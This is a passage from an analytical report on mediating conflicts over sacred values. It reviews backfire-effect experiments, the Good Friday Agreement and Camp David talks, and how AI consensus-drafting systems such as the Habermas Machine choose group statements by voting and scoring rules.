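Participants reported their anger and disgust, and the researchers also measured support for violent opposition to the deal, partly by asking participants to predict how much their own community would support it. The material addition reduced both outrage and support for violence among non-absolutist settlers and students, as ordinary bargaining theory predicts. It increased both among absolutist settlers, students and refugees, which researchers call the backfire effect.

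The source of the money does not explain the effect, since Israel paid in the students' deals and outside powers paid in the others. Two of the additions offered no money and instead promised a life free of violence. Mediators usually think of that as the purpose of a deal, but absolutists apparently saw even that as an offer in exchange for something they would not trade away.

An average can hide such a split. If the 54% of settlers who were not absolutists had softened by one point on some scale, and the 46% who were absolutists had hardened by one point, the group's mean would have moved by only 0.08 points. A mediator who looked only at the mean would conclude that the money had made no difference, even though it had made nearly half the group angrier.

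The researchers randomly assigned which deal people read, but not who was an absolutist, so some other difference between absolutists and non-absolutists, such as religiosity or party loyalty, might explain their opposite reactions. The two groups also differ less clearly than the main result suggests. Sheikh, Ginges and Atran (2013) report in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict* that, in the 2007 data, incentives to give up the right of return backfired even among people who did not class it as sacred. The survey question may miss some people for whom a value is sacred, or people can resent a payment for other reasons.

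Ginges and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction and so halve the p value. This is defensible for a prediction made in advance, and most of the results would remain significant in a two-tailed test. The p values for the effect of incentives on violence, for example, were no higher than 0.0065, or 0.013 after doubling. A bigger problem is that the deals were hypothetical. Respondents gave up nothing by rejecting a billion dollars in a survey, so the experiments cannot rule out that some absolutists would accept a real offer. They still provide narrower evidence against the "pseudosacred" view, because a person who was only holding out for a better price should not become angrier as the price improves.

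### Recognition and apology

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect to money. Absolutists in all three samples were less outraged by a deal when the other side also compromised on something it held sacred. Support for violence fell among absolutist refugees and, less certainly, among absolutist settlers (one-tailed p = 0.06). Ginges and colleagues report no such fall among the students.

They also report that symbolic concessions multiplied the odds of intense anger and disgust among students by 0.518, the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by 0.25, and the odds that a refugee would feel joy at news of a suicide attack by 0.519. The odds of a reaction are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. Suppose that half the students reacted to the plain deal with intense anger, which makes the odds 1 to 1. Multiplying by 0.518 gives odds of about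 0.52 to 1, or 34 students in every 100. The number of angry students would fall by about a third, less than the multiplier might suggest.

The settlers' multiplier is tentative evidence, although it looks like the most impressive of the three. It describes the most extreme responses in the sample where the result for overall support for violence had a p value of 0.06. The concession may have mattered mainly to the settlers who were readiest to endorse violence. That would be valuable to know, since a few people can wreck a peace agreement, but confirming it would take a larger study.

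Ginges and colleagues found that the concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that the deal would succeed peacefully, which suggests that an apology does not help simply by making a deal look more workable. Their explanation is that people want losses over sacred values to be fair, so one side minds giving up something sacred less when the other side does too. In Tetlock's terms, the concession turns a taboo trade-off into something closer to a tragic one, with a sacred value on each side.

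But the concessions in the table are of two kinds. An apology or an act of recognition honours the values of the side that receives it, whereas a renunciation requires the side that makes it to give up something sacred. The experiments were not designed to separate the effects of respect and shared loss, although a mediator would need to know which one makes a concession effective. A sincere acknowledgement might help even when the speaker gives up little if respect is what matters, but if shared loss is what matters, a gesture will help only when the side making it gives up something it values.

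Recognizing the other side's claims requires no material concession, but the people who would have to do it may find it as objectionable as giving up territory. In the table, Israeli recognition that the right of return is historically legitimate is the symbolic addition in one of the refugees' deals and the painful compromise in one of the settlers' deals. Palestinian recognition of a Jewish right to the land also appears in both roles. A mediator therefore cannot simply add such recognition to a draft to calm the other side.

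Atran, Axelrod and Davis likewise argue in *Sacred Barriers to Conflict Resolution* that settling disputes over sacred values may require concessions that acknowledge the opponent's core concerns. Prominent figures on both sides have told researchers that an apology or recognition would have to come before bargaining.

### Iran's nuclear programme

Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, asked whether a recent political issue could produce the same reaction, and whether threats as well as rewards would backfire. They recruited 1,997 Iranians online, some of them living abroad. The participants were mostly male and well educated, so they did not represent the country. In the first experiment, 1,418 people considered a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear energy programmes. Some read only about this deal,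 while others also read that the United Nations would pay Iran $40 billion, or that it would impose more sanctions if Iran refused.

Only 14% of participants held nuclear energy sacred. Within that group, those who read about the payment or the sanctions approved of the deal less and predicted more public anger than those who read the plain version. The evidence was modest for approval (p = 0.041, one-tailed) and firmer for anger (p = 0.013). Dehghani and colleagues had merged the payment and sanctions groups, which did not differ significantly, so the finding concerns material pressure in general and does not establish that the money alone would have backfired. The remaining participants reacted similarly to all the versions, so the $40 billion offer did not measurably increase approval in either group.

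The second experiment, with 579 people, asked about nuclear weapons instead of nuclear energy. 13% held the programme sacred, and there was no backfire. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that the effect was specific to nuclear energy, which Iranian leaders had presented as a national right, while many clerics had declared the use of nuclear weapons forbidden. This explanation is plausible, but the statistics support it only weakly. Only 75 people in the second experiment held the programme sacred, too few to detect a moderate effect reliably, and the pattern did not differ significantly between the two experiments for either anger (p = 0.067) or approval (p = 0.55).

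The study is more useful for testing a rival explanation of the backfire effect, that people react badly to a sweetener because they infer that a deal which needs one must contain a trap. Dehghani and colleagues asked participants how misleading they thought the deal was, and controlling for their answers did not change the results. A single question cannot capture every kind of distrust, but suspicion does not seem to be the main cause.

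### How well the backfire effect has held up

Sheikh and colleagues list successful replications in Iran, in Indonesia over Islamic law, and in India over Kashmir and the Babri Masjid. The Indian study, *Group Identity Salience in Sacred Value Based Cultural Conflict*, examines the dispute at Ayodhya. Dehghani and colleagues cite the Indian work for the more cautious point that the consequences of holding a value sacred may vary by issue.

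These replications cover several countries and religions, but they come from a small group of collaborators, and each involved at least one of Ginges, Atran and Medin, who all worked on the 2007 paper. Independent replications among people living with violent conflict are hard to find, and so are published failures. The result for Iranian weapons is a rare null finding, and it comes from the same group. With so few outside tests, the backfire effect is a well-supported hypothesis about some conflicts, but mediators cannot yet assume it applies to every dispute. A convincing new test would come from another team, fix its analysis in advance, and include enough absolutists to study payments and threats separately.

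Dehghani and colleagues mention a suggestion that backfire should be part of the definition of a sacred value. This would make the theory circular, because any value that failed to produce the effect would not count as sacred, and no experiment could contradict the theory. The "however great the benefit" question avoids this problem because it identifies absolutists independently of how they react to an incentive.

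Researchers also disagree about why people refuse to trade. The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* argues that sacred values are powerful because they remove the need for trade-offs, the hardest part of any decision. On this account, people dislike an offer because it makes them reconsider a question the value had settled. That would explain why they refuse, but it explains less clearly why a larger offer should increase their support for violence.

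People may also refuse to compromise partly to show loyalty to their group. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes a 2019 talk in which Juliana Black presented two preregistered studies. In one, people who would never sign a petition against one of their political values were more likely to call that value central to their social identity. In the other, participants who read that a group's norm was sacred saw it as more central to the group than participants who read that it was open to compromise. The studies did not test the backfire effect, but they fit the idea that people refuse loudly to show fellow members they can be trusted. If so, absolutists should be more willing to compromise in private. The Iranian results count somewhat against this, since people still reacted badly to incentives in an online survey, though some may have doubted that their answers were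 anonymous.

### Devoted actors and social pressure

Sheikh and colleagues tested whether other people's opinions have less effect on "devoted actors", the field's term for people who treat an issue in a conflict as sacred. They asked 1,200 Palestinians to rank eight values, including the right of return and sovereignty over the airspace and borders of a future state. Before the ranking, interviewers mentioned the conflict in general, Palestinian support for one of these two values, or Israeli opposition to it.

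In the comparison group, people who did not hold sovereignty sacred ranked it 1.93 places below the average of the other values. Among similar people, the gap was 0.97 places for those who had heard about Palestinian support and 0.59 for those who had heard about Israeli opposition. Among devoted actors, the gap hardly varied, at 0.97, 0.91 and 0.84. The reminders did not affect anyone's ranking of the right of return, perhaps because it was already well established.

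No condition in Sheikh and colleagues' experiment told devoted actors that their own community now favoured giving up the claim to sovereignty, the kind of pressure that matters most to a mediator. Their conclusion that sacred values are relatively immune to social influence is therefore broader than the experiment supports. Both kinds of reminder made uncommitted people value sovereignty more, bringing them roughly level with the devoted actors. But only about 16% of the sample, or roughly 40 people in each condition, did not hold sovereignty sacred. Their ranking of it also tended to rise after reminders about the right of return, so they may have been rallying to the national cause in general.

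In a second survey, Sheikh and colleagues asked 555 Palestinian adolescents how distant the Nakba (the displacement of Palestinians in 1948) felt. Those who held the right of return sacred placed it 0.73 points closer on a ten-point scale than the others did, though they were just as accurate about how many years had passed. The survey also asked the adolescents to imagine an Israeli invasion during which they could leave on a pilgrimage to Mecca. Among those who held all three core issues of the conflict sacred, 75% said they would refuse to go, compared with 61% of the others. A mediator who hopes that old grievances will fade with time may have to wait longer when people hold these issues sacred.

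Attachment to a group seems to add to the effect of a sacred value. Sheikh (2016) reports that Moroccans were most willing to make costly sacrifices for strict Islamic law if they held it sacred and felt fused with a close, family-like group of friends. In Spain, people who held democracy sacred and felt fused with such a group were the most willing to make sacrifices for democracy after a reminder of jihadist terrorism. If these friendships help sustain the commitment, a chatbot that talks to each person alone may have little influence on people who then go back to the same friends.

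### When people put a sacred value to use

*Instrumental use erodes sacred values* (Ruttan, 2021) describes experiments in which money weakened a sacred value, rather than strengthening it as in the backfire effect. People who read an Earth Day greeting from NASCAR, the American stock-car racing organisation, had less respect for the day than people who read a similar message from a conservation group. In another study, participants became less likely to donate to an environmental cause after reading a fictional report that many organisations had launched environmental campaigns for profit.

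These results are compatible with the backfire effect because the situations differ. A settler who receives an offer for the land faces a direct threat to the value and can defend it by refusing. Someone who sees a company use Earth Day for publicity has nothing to refuse, and may gradually learn to see such use as normal. Ruttan's examples come from consumer culture, where less is at stake than in a war, so it is uncertain whether the same erosion would occur at Ayodhya or in Jerusalem.

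If it did, a mediator could cause it while trying to be respectful. For example, a mediator might praise both communities' devotion to the holy site in every draft of a settlement, each time before requesting a concession. Worshippers might eventually hear the language of devotion as a bargaining technique. Their attachment could weaken although nobody had given them a reason to change their minds, which would be a form of flattening.

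### Consequences for a mediator

Raising an offer after a refusal is reasonable when the dispute is about interests, but it can make matters worse with people who hold the issue sacred. A mediator therefore needs to find out which parts of a dispute are sacred, and to whom, before naming a figure. AI mediators that readily suggest trade-offs need the same caution. Keeping money separate from the sacred claim may also be safer. At Ayodhya, a mediator could have discussed funds for schools and roads as something the town needed regardless of who received the plot. These experiments did not test that arrangement, and a suspicious community might still have seen the funds as a bribe.

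Recognition has better evidence, but it has to come from the other party. The participants were responding to what Israel or the Palestinians would concede. The experiments provide no evidence that a mediator's own statement that both sides have suffered would calm anyone. Before drafting an apology, a mediator would have to ask the people who would make it whether they could do so sincerely, and some will regard apologizing as a betrayal.

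Tetlock's finding about redescription is riskier to use. A mediator could probably win some consent by calling a payment "redress" or a surrender "a sacrifice for peace". An accurate new description may help people see what the deal involves, but if the mediator chose it only to reduce resistance, the payment is still a price for giving up something sacred.

None of the experiments shows that anyone gave up a sacred value. Ginges and colleagues measured anger, support for violence and expectations of success, and Sheikh and colleagues found that their reminders did not change how many people called a value sacred. A refugee who is less angry after Israel recognises the right of return may believe in that right as firmly as before, and may still vote against the deal.

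## How peace negotiators have handled incompatible claims

In February and March 2007, researchers asked Israeli and Palestinian politicians about peace deals similar to those used in surveys. Unlike survey respondents, these politicians might have had to sign a deal and defend it at home. They were leaders of Hamas in Damascus and Gaza, of its rival Fateh in Ramallah, and of Israel's parties in Jerusalem and Tel Aviv.

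Atran and Axelrod (2008), in *Reframing Sacred Values*, report that Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, refused a peace that did not include the right of return. When the researchers added American money for rebuilding, he refused more sharply, saying "we do not sell ourselves for any amount". He said an Israeli apology for 1948 would matter, but only as a beginning, because something had to be done about the lost houses and land. The researchers asked Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, about two states along the 1967 borders if every major Palestinian faction recognised the Jewish people's right to a state. Netanyahu said "OK", but wanted proof of sincerity, new Palestinian textbooks, and a border that would put Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles.

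Like the survey participants, Abu Marzouk responded better to a symbolic concession than to money. But both leaders treated such a concession as a condition for starting to negotiate, and immediately raised the issues of houses and missiles. *Israel, Palestine, and the Power of Apology* (Atran and Ginges, 2009), a shorter account, omits Netanyahu's demand about the border, which makes recognition look more powerful than it was. Interviews are also weak evidence of what politicians would do, because saying a conditional yes to foreign researchers doesn't commit them to anything.

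### Keeping a value and changing what it requires

Atran and Axelrod propose that negotiators leave a sacred value alone and work on how people apply it. Religious commandments survive partly because believers can reinterpret them. Orthodox and Reform Jews, for example, both keep the Sabbath holy but disagree about whether they may drive on it.

One proposal is to drop false claims that have become attached to a value. Hamas could disown the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery cited in its 1988 covenant, without giving up its claim to the land. Another is to rank values temporarily, as David Ben-Gurion did when he put gaining a state ahead of holding Jerusalem and accepted a partition that left Israel without the city. A party can also distinguish its own principles from a government's duties. Ghazi Hamad of Hamas said that a Hamas-led government could acknowledge Israel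 if Palestinians approved this in a referendum, even if Hamas itself still called for Israel's end.

A fourth proposal is to postpone the goal indefinitely. The founder of Hamas offered Israel a ten-year *hudna*, or truce, and at times spoke of renewing it for up to a hundred years. Many Israelis suspect that such a truce would only give Hamas time to rearm. Ami Ayalon, a former head of Israel's internal security agency, thought a truce could permit dialogue if it banned military preparations and did not rule out later recognition. His conditions are sensible because the other side can check conduct more easily than how somebody interprets a value.

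The main historical example is Japan's surrender in 1945. The United States had promised its people and allies that it would accept only unconditional surrender, while Japan insisted on keeping its emperor. American advisers, including the anthropologists Ruth Benedict and Margaret Mead, argued that the Japanese would be less likely to fight to the death if the Americans respected the emperor. According to Atran and Axelrod, the United States then reinterpreted its demand by making clear that he could keep his title and liberty.

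The actual exchange was vaguer. Washington's reply of 11 August placed the emperor's authority under the Allied commander and left Japan's eventual form of government to its people, but promised nothing about the emperor personally. The United States had dropped two atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had declared war within the previous week, so nobody can isolate what the wording contributed to Japan's surrender. The victims of Japan's war elsewhere in Asia had no say in whether the emperor would stand trial.

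Atran and Axelrod's examples of apologies raise a similar problem of hindsight. In 1951 Israel badly needed money but would not discuss compensation until West Germany publicly expressed contrition. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer did so in September, while claiming that most Germans had abhorred the crimes against the Jews. Atran and Axelrod call this half-hearted but sufficient. In 2004 the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, apologised for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq but blamed a few soldiers, and much of the Arab world dismissed the apology as insincere. Both men limited the blame on their own side, so a mediator with only the two texts would have struggled to predict which apology would work.

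### Identity and consent in the Good Friday Agreement

Northern Ireland cannot both stay in the United Kingdom, as unionists want, and become part of a united Ireland, as nationalists want. About 3,500 people died in three decades of violence before the British and Irish governments and most of the local parties reached *The Northern Ireland Peace Agreement* (1998), usually called the Good Friday Agreement, on 10 April 1998.

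The Good Friday Agreement gives everyone in Northern Ireland the right to be accepted "as Irish or British, or both", and to hold both citizenships, even if sovereignty later changes. A nationalist can therefore be fully Irish under British rule, and a unionist would remain British in a united Ireland. Because one person's citizenship does not limit anyone else's, the negotiators could satisfy both communities on identity while the dispute over territory continued.

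The clauses on sovereignty set out a procedure for deciding Northern Ireland's status rather than settling it. The two governments recognise both the wish for a united Ireland and the majority's wish to remain in the United Kingdom as legitimate, and accept that it would be wrong to change Northern Ireland's status without the consent of a majority there. The British minister responsible must call a poll if a majority for unity appears likely, though not within seven years of an earlier poll. If the North votes for unity and the South agrees, both governments must legislate for it. Whichever state governs must do so with "rigorous impartiality" between the communities, which partly answers the worry about what a party will do once it becomes the stronger one.

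The parties gave up legal and political claims, though nobody had to call their aspiration mistaken. Ireland's constitution had claimed the whole island as national territory, and Ireland replaced that claim with a "firm will" to unite the island's people by consent. Unionists accepted that a majority of one could take them out of the United Kingdom. Leahy (2025) writes in *The Rocky Road to Decommissioning* that Irish republicans, the nationalists whose armed wing was the Irish Republican Army (IRA), had wanted a single vote of the whole island. They got two separate votes, which lets a Northern majority block unity. The two sides had been fighting partly over which population was entitled to decide, and this procedure largely settled that question in the unionists' favour.

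### What ambiguity about weapons bought and cost

The negotiators were much less precise about the IRA's weapons. The participants committed themselves to the disarmament of all paramilitary groups. They promised to use "any influence they may have" to achieve it within two years of the referendums, in the context of carrying out the whole settlement. They did not say whether Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, could join the government before disarmament began. Unionists could point to another paragraph, which reserved office for people who used only non-violent means.

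Jonathan Powell, chief of staff to British prime minister Tony Blair, later called the Good Friday Agreement "creatively ambiguous". *Creatively Ambiguous*, in the London Review of Books, recounts that republicans could be told disarmament was not required and unionists that it was essential. Blair also gave David Trimble, the leader of the Ulster Unionist Party, a side letter that appeared to promise an early start on disarmament but was not part of the Agreement.

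In return, the governments got a text that both communities' leaders could present to voters. On 22 May 1998, 71% voted for it in Northern Ireland and over 94% in the Republic, according to *The Belfast/Good Friday Agreement*. The IRA's ceasefire of July 1997 held, although a splinter group bombed Omagh in August 1998 and killed 29 people.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1999 | Trimble is still refusing to form a government before disarmament starts |
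| December 1999 | Power-sharing begins, eighteen months after the referendums |
| 11 February 2000 | London suspends power-sharing because the IRA has not started to disarm |
| May 2000 | The two-year target passes; the IRA promises to put its arms beyond use, and power-sharing resumes |
| October 2001 | The IRA puts its first weapons beyond use |
| October 2002 | London suspends the institutions again, after allegations of republican spying |
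| 2005 | The IRA completes its disarmament, five years late |
| May 2007 | Power-sharing resumes |

The London Review of Books' *What Happened to Good Friday* describes the ambiguity as a trap in which the two key parties caught themselves. By May 2003 Blair was asking for a "very clear, very specific undertaking" that paramilitary activity would stop, in a statement archived by CAIN, the University of Ulster's record of the conflict. In that November's election, the Democratic Unionist Party, which had opposed the Agreement, overtook Trimble's party.

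Scholars disagree about how much of this to blame on the wording. Some historians think republicans kept their weapons to extract concessions until the attacks of 11 September 2001 made that untenable. Leahy, drawing on newly released British and Irish state papers, memoirs and interviews, mainly blames slow reform by London and the unionists. Britain had promised in the Agreement to publish a strategy for returning security to normal, but its commanders resisted giving up their watchtowers in south Armagh. After talks at Weston Park in July 2001, the two governments listed specific installations for demolition, and the IRA began to disarm in October. This sequence fits Leahy's argument, but the 11 September attacks also came before the IRA began to disarm, and former republicans have an obvious interest in blaming London. If Leahy is right, a clearer sentence about weapons would not have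 been enough to end the deadlock.

The National Interest's *The Long Spoons of Ulster* argues that an agreement might have been impossible without the ambiguity. That is plausible, but it is a judgement made in hindsight, knowing that the IRA did not go back to war. If it had, people would now cite the same phrase as a warning. Vagueness deceives nobody when each side knows about both readings, but the negotiators did not meet that condition. They may well have known about both readings themselves, but their followers heard different assurances.

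### Does power-sharing harden identities?

The Agreement also required members of the new Assembly to register as nationalist, unionist or other. Important decisions need the support of either more than half of all members voting, including more than half of the nationalists and more than half of the unionists, or 60% of all members voting, including at least 40% of each of those two groups.

Suppose that all 108 members vote: 45 nationalists, 45 unionists and 18 others. A measure backed by 28 nationalists and 27 unionists passes with 55 votes, but one backed by every nationalist, every "other" and 17 unionists fails with 80. Members who decline both labels therefore have less influence over the decisions that matter most.

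The political scientist Donald Horowitz has long argued that such arrangements reward politicians for speaking only to their own community. John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary, who defend power-sharing, reply that the divisions existed before the arrangements did. Majority rule, which Northern Ireland had until 1972, kept one community permanently in office. They also point out that most ministries are allocated by the number of seats each party holds, regardless of how its members identify.

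Some voters have moved away from the two blocs. The Alliance Party, whose members register as "other", won 6 of 108 seats in 1998 and 17 of 90 in 2022. The change might have come sooner under different rules, but nobody can test that. On balance, the reply is a better justification for protecting both communities than for giving some members' votes less weight. The same objection applies to any mediator, human or AI, that sorts people into camps before counting their approval.

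### Camp David and the holy places

Voters could decide Northern Ireland's future, but no vote could settle who owns the Temple Mount, or Haram al-Sharif. Jewish tradition places the ancient Temples at the site, where the al-Aqsa mosque now stands. In July 2000, President Bill Clinton brought the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Barak, and the Palestinian leader, Yasser Arafat, to Camp David for two weeks of talks about this and the other issues between them. *Peace Talks on Jerusalem* (Lehrs, 2013) reconstructs the talks from memoirs, interviews and documents.

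Barak first tried to put off the question of Jerusalem. He feared the Israeli public's reaction and barred his delegates from negotiating over the city before the summit, so the section on it in their draft was blank. Arafat would not accept a delay of "even two hours". At the summit, Clinton suggested postponing the question for five years. The Palestinian negotiator Saeb Erekat objected that once everything else was settled, Israel would have no reason to give way on Jerusalem. He proposed postponing the refugee question too, which would also have denied Israel the end to claims it wanted, and the Israeli side refused.

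The negotiators also tried to separate control of the site from title to it. Barak offered the Palestinians custodianship of the Haram under Israeli sovereignty. Other ideas included a lease, "custodial" sovereignty for the Palestinians with "residual" sovereignty for Israel, and a horizontal division that would have given the Palestinians the surface and Israel the chambers underneath. After the summit, mediators suggested assigning sovereignty to God, and Arafat remarked that divine sovereignty existed everywhere, "even in the White House".

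None of these formulas worked, although according to Clinton the two sides differed little over how to run Jerusalem. Barak argued that no Jewish prime minister could hand over sovereignty above the Holy of Holies, the innermost part of the Temple. Arafat wrote that Muslims and Christians everywhere would reject Israeli sovereignty over their holy places. Each claimed that he had no right to give up sovereignty, much as the Waqf Board claimed that it had no right to give up the site at Ayodhya.

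### Rival accounts of the failure

In The New York Review of Books' *An Interview with Ehud Barak*, Barak explains the failure of the Camp David talks by saying that Arafat refused every offer and never made a counterproposal. In *Camp David*, Robert Malley, who had served on Clinton's team, and Hussein Agha, who had long been involved in Palestinian affairs, dispute the story of a generous Israeli offer and a Palestinian leader who simply refused it. Dennis Ross, who had led the American team, replied that Malley and Agha had left out Arafat's mistakes, in an exchange also titled *Camp David* (Ross, Grinstein and colleagues, 2001).

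Lehrs's reconstruction counts against the simplest version of Barak's account. The Palestinians accepted Israeli sovereignty over the Western Wall, the Old City's Jewish Quarter and the Jewish neighbourhoods built in East Jerusalem after 1967. But Arafat insisted on full Palestinian sovereignty over the Haram, although Erekat raised the idea that neither side should have sovereignty there.

Other explanations concern how the talks were conducted. Dumper (2000), in *Jerusalem and the Illusion of Israeli Sovereignty*, argues that Israel and the United States offered Arafat more than he had expected on settlements, refugees and borders to get him to accept overall Israeli sovereignty in Jerusalem. That tactic failed in a way that resembles the backfire effect in the surveys, but Arafat also had Arab governments and his own public to consider. Brookings' *Peace Hasn't Got a Prayer if Conflict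 Turns Religious* blames both sides for turning a national dispute into a religious one. The Israelis did infuriate the Palestinians by asking for a Jewish prayer area on the site, a new demand in the talks, but the site had been sacred to both peoples long before then.

A commentary in The Jerusalem Post (2000) argues that Barak and Clinton aimed too high by seeking a final end to the conflict. The history of the site gives this some support. Since 1967, a Muslim endowment had run the compound while Israel controlled security and claimed sovereignty. The arrangement was tense and favoured the stronger party, but it had lasted 33 years without agreement on who owned the site. A treaty that ended all claims would have had to settle ownership.

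Malley (2001) warned that each side's version of the summit would come to be treated as unquestionable truth. Writers on negotiation run a similar risk when they compare Camp David with Belfast. The Northern Irish talks lasted nearly two years and followed a military stalemate, while the Camp David delegations had two weeks and had hardly prepared to discuss Jerusalem. Because the talks differed in so many ways, comparing them cannot show that one set of drafting techniques works and another fails.

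### What each move can lose

The negotiators in these cases used five moves that a mediator could copy, and each can flatten the disagreement in its own way.

| Move | Example | Flattening it risks | Partial safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition without renunciation | The right to be Irish, British or both | Omission of the grievance behind the identity | Record the grievance as well |
| Deliberate ambiguity | The IRA's weapons | Vague wording | Tell each side the other's reading, and set a date for returning to it |
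| Deferral | Postponing Jerusalem for five years | Conviction weakened by fatigue | Fix an end date and limit changes in the meantime |
| Agreement on procedure | A poll on Irish unity | Omission of the dispute over who may vote | Record who objected to the choice of voters |
| Separating access from title | Palestinian custodianship of the Haram | Pricing, with practical control as payment for the title | State that both claims to the title still stand |

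When an agreement recognizes a side's claims generously, it is easier to miss what it omits. Sinn Féin told an international panel in 1996 that Northern Ireland had been "arbitrarily created". Two years later, the Good Friday Agreement affirmed the republican aspiration to unity but left out this complaint about the past. Republicans may have thought the omission acceptable, but someone who knew their position only from the Agreement would not know why they had fought.

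Some diplomats who defer incompatible claims want the convictions behind them to weaken. Atran and Ginges describe a hope that progress on electricity, water and the economy will make people forget the deeper issues, but they predict that it will have the opposite effect. If people did forget, the conflict might well become easier to manage, but nobody would have answered their claims.

An offer of access to a holy place becomes a trade when the recipient has to give up its claim to sovereignty in return. At Camp David the Israelis suggested a Palestinian presidential compound inside the Old City, which Arafat called a "small island surrounded by Israeli soldiers". In 2008 the Israeli prime minister Ehud Olmert came closer to leaving both sides' claims intact by proposing that Israel, the Palestinian state, the United States, Jordan and Saudi Arabia jointly administer the holy places. The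 Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, neither accepted nor rejected the whole plan, and the Palestinians remained reluctant to postpone the question of sovereignty. The talks stopped after Olmert resigned and war broke out in Gaza.

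## How consensus-finding systems choose a statement

An AI system that drafts for a group chooses a statement by a rule, usually by scoring many drafts and keeping the one that scores best, whereas the negotiators in Belfast and at Camp David relied on judgement. Developers have published several of these rules, so readers can work out which kinds of text each one favours before anyone uses the systems. The ratings and votes in the worked examples are invented.

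### Inside the Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the following process for a group of about five people, which takes some 15 minutes per question:

1. Each member has five minutes to write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes a batch of candidate group statements.
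3. A reward model, trained to predict how much a given person will approve of a text, scores every candidate for every member. The system turns each member's scores into a predicted ranking.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and keeps one winner. The system repeats this until it has four drafts.
5. The members rank the four drafts themselves, and the Schulze method again picks the winner.
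6. Each member privately criticises the winning draft. The language model writes new candidates from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the selection runs again.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The members' own votes therefore decide between only four drafts in each round. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reports that each batch contains 16 drafts, so the simulated elections discard 60 of 64 before the members see any. If the only draft about Ayodhya that mentioned the demolition of the mosque were among those 60, the members would never know it existed.

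The developers trained the reward model on participants' rankings of four statements. *habermas machine*, an explainer on LessWrong, describes how they split each ranking into pairs and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives every statement a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If statement A scores a and statement B scores b, the person prefers A with probability eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ). A statement that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. Adding ten points to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so no particular score marks a statement as unacceptable.

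The Schulze method compares drafts two at a time. A draft that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote wins. Sometimes no draft does. In a group of nine, A might beat B by 6 to 3, B might beat C by 7 to 2, and C might beat A by 5 to 4. When three drafts form a cycle like this, the method in effect ignores the narrowest victory, here C's over A, so A wins.

The developers chose this rule partly so that a popular position would not split its vote and lose when the language model worded it in several ways. The drawback, according to Chooi and colleagues, is that if the model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority, the insulting one wins if even a slight majority prefers it.

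### Five members and two drafts

The machine's predecessor used scores instead of rankings. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, had a language model write 16 candidates, predicted each member's agreement with each one, and combined the predictions with a social welfare function, a formula that turns individual scores into one score for the group:

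W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) ÷ n]^(1 ÷ (1−α))

Here uᵢ is the predicted agreement of member i, n is the number of members, and α sets how much the formula penalises inequality between them. When α is 0, W is the plain average, which economists call utilitarian. When α is 1, the formula takes a limiting form that ranks drafts by the product of the members' scores. As α grows without limit, the ranking comes to depend only on the least satisfied member. Economists call this version Rawlsian, although Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, not opinion statements.

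Suppose five members rate two drafts on a seven-point scale. Draft P gets 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1. Draft Q gets 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4.

| Rule | P | Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.0 | 4.8 | P |
| Head-to-head vote | 4 votes | 1 vote | P |
| Product of the scores | 1,296 | 2,500 | Q |
| Least satisfied member's score | 1 | 4 | Q |

P gives four members one more point each than Q does and the fifth member three fewer, so P has the higher average. A little concern for equality is enough to reverse the result, since Q wins once α passes about 0.33. With just two drafts, the Schulze method is a simple majority vote, so it chooses P.

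Whether P should win depends on why the fifth member gave it a 1. If she would not endorse it under any circumstances, then P is not common ground.

A ranking cannot show that a draft crosses a member's red line, meaning that she would refuse to sign it. The fifth member ranks Q above P, and her ranking would be the same if she rated P at 3. Even if she would refuse to sign either draft, she must still rank one of them first. Scores preserve more information, but a 1 can still mean either strong dislike or refusal. The least-satisfied rule also returns a winner when every draft crosses somebody's red line. To respect red lines, a system would have to ask about them separately and be able to return no statement.

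There are still good reasons to use rankings. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues call it questionable to weigh the strength of one person's preference directly against another's, and warn that scoring lets people gain by exaggerating. In the example, the fifth member could raise Q's average to 5.2, enough to win under the averaging rule, by rating it 6 instead of 4. Under the least-satisfied rule, one member could block almost any draft with a low score. Delegates in an identity-based conflict have a motive to call everything sacred, and they would be tempted to do the same if asked separately about their red lines. A mediator probably has to accept some bluffing to learn about real refusals.

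Critiques partly make up for what the ballot leaves out. A member can write that she will never sign a text that omits the demolition, and the language model may then add it. In trials, revised statements incorporated minority critiques on average. But the system still chooses among the revised drafts by ranking, so the fifth member's refusal again counts as one ballot in five.

Larger groups may make this worse. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further rounds. Residents could inspect the result at every level, which is an advantage over a single summary. But suppose 200 of the residents share a grievance and sit two to a table. They could lose the vote at all 100 tables, and the later rounds would then work from statements that omit the grievance. If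 they filled 20 tables of their own, their grievance would at least reach the second round.

### Giving minorities a veto

Chooi and colleagues propose protecting minorities with the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A coalition of voters can block a statement if its members all prefer the same large enough share of the alternatives to it. Smaller coalitions need a larger share. For example, 30% of the voters can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of more than 70% of the alternatives to it. The core consists of every statement that no coalition can block.

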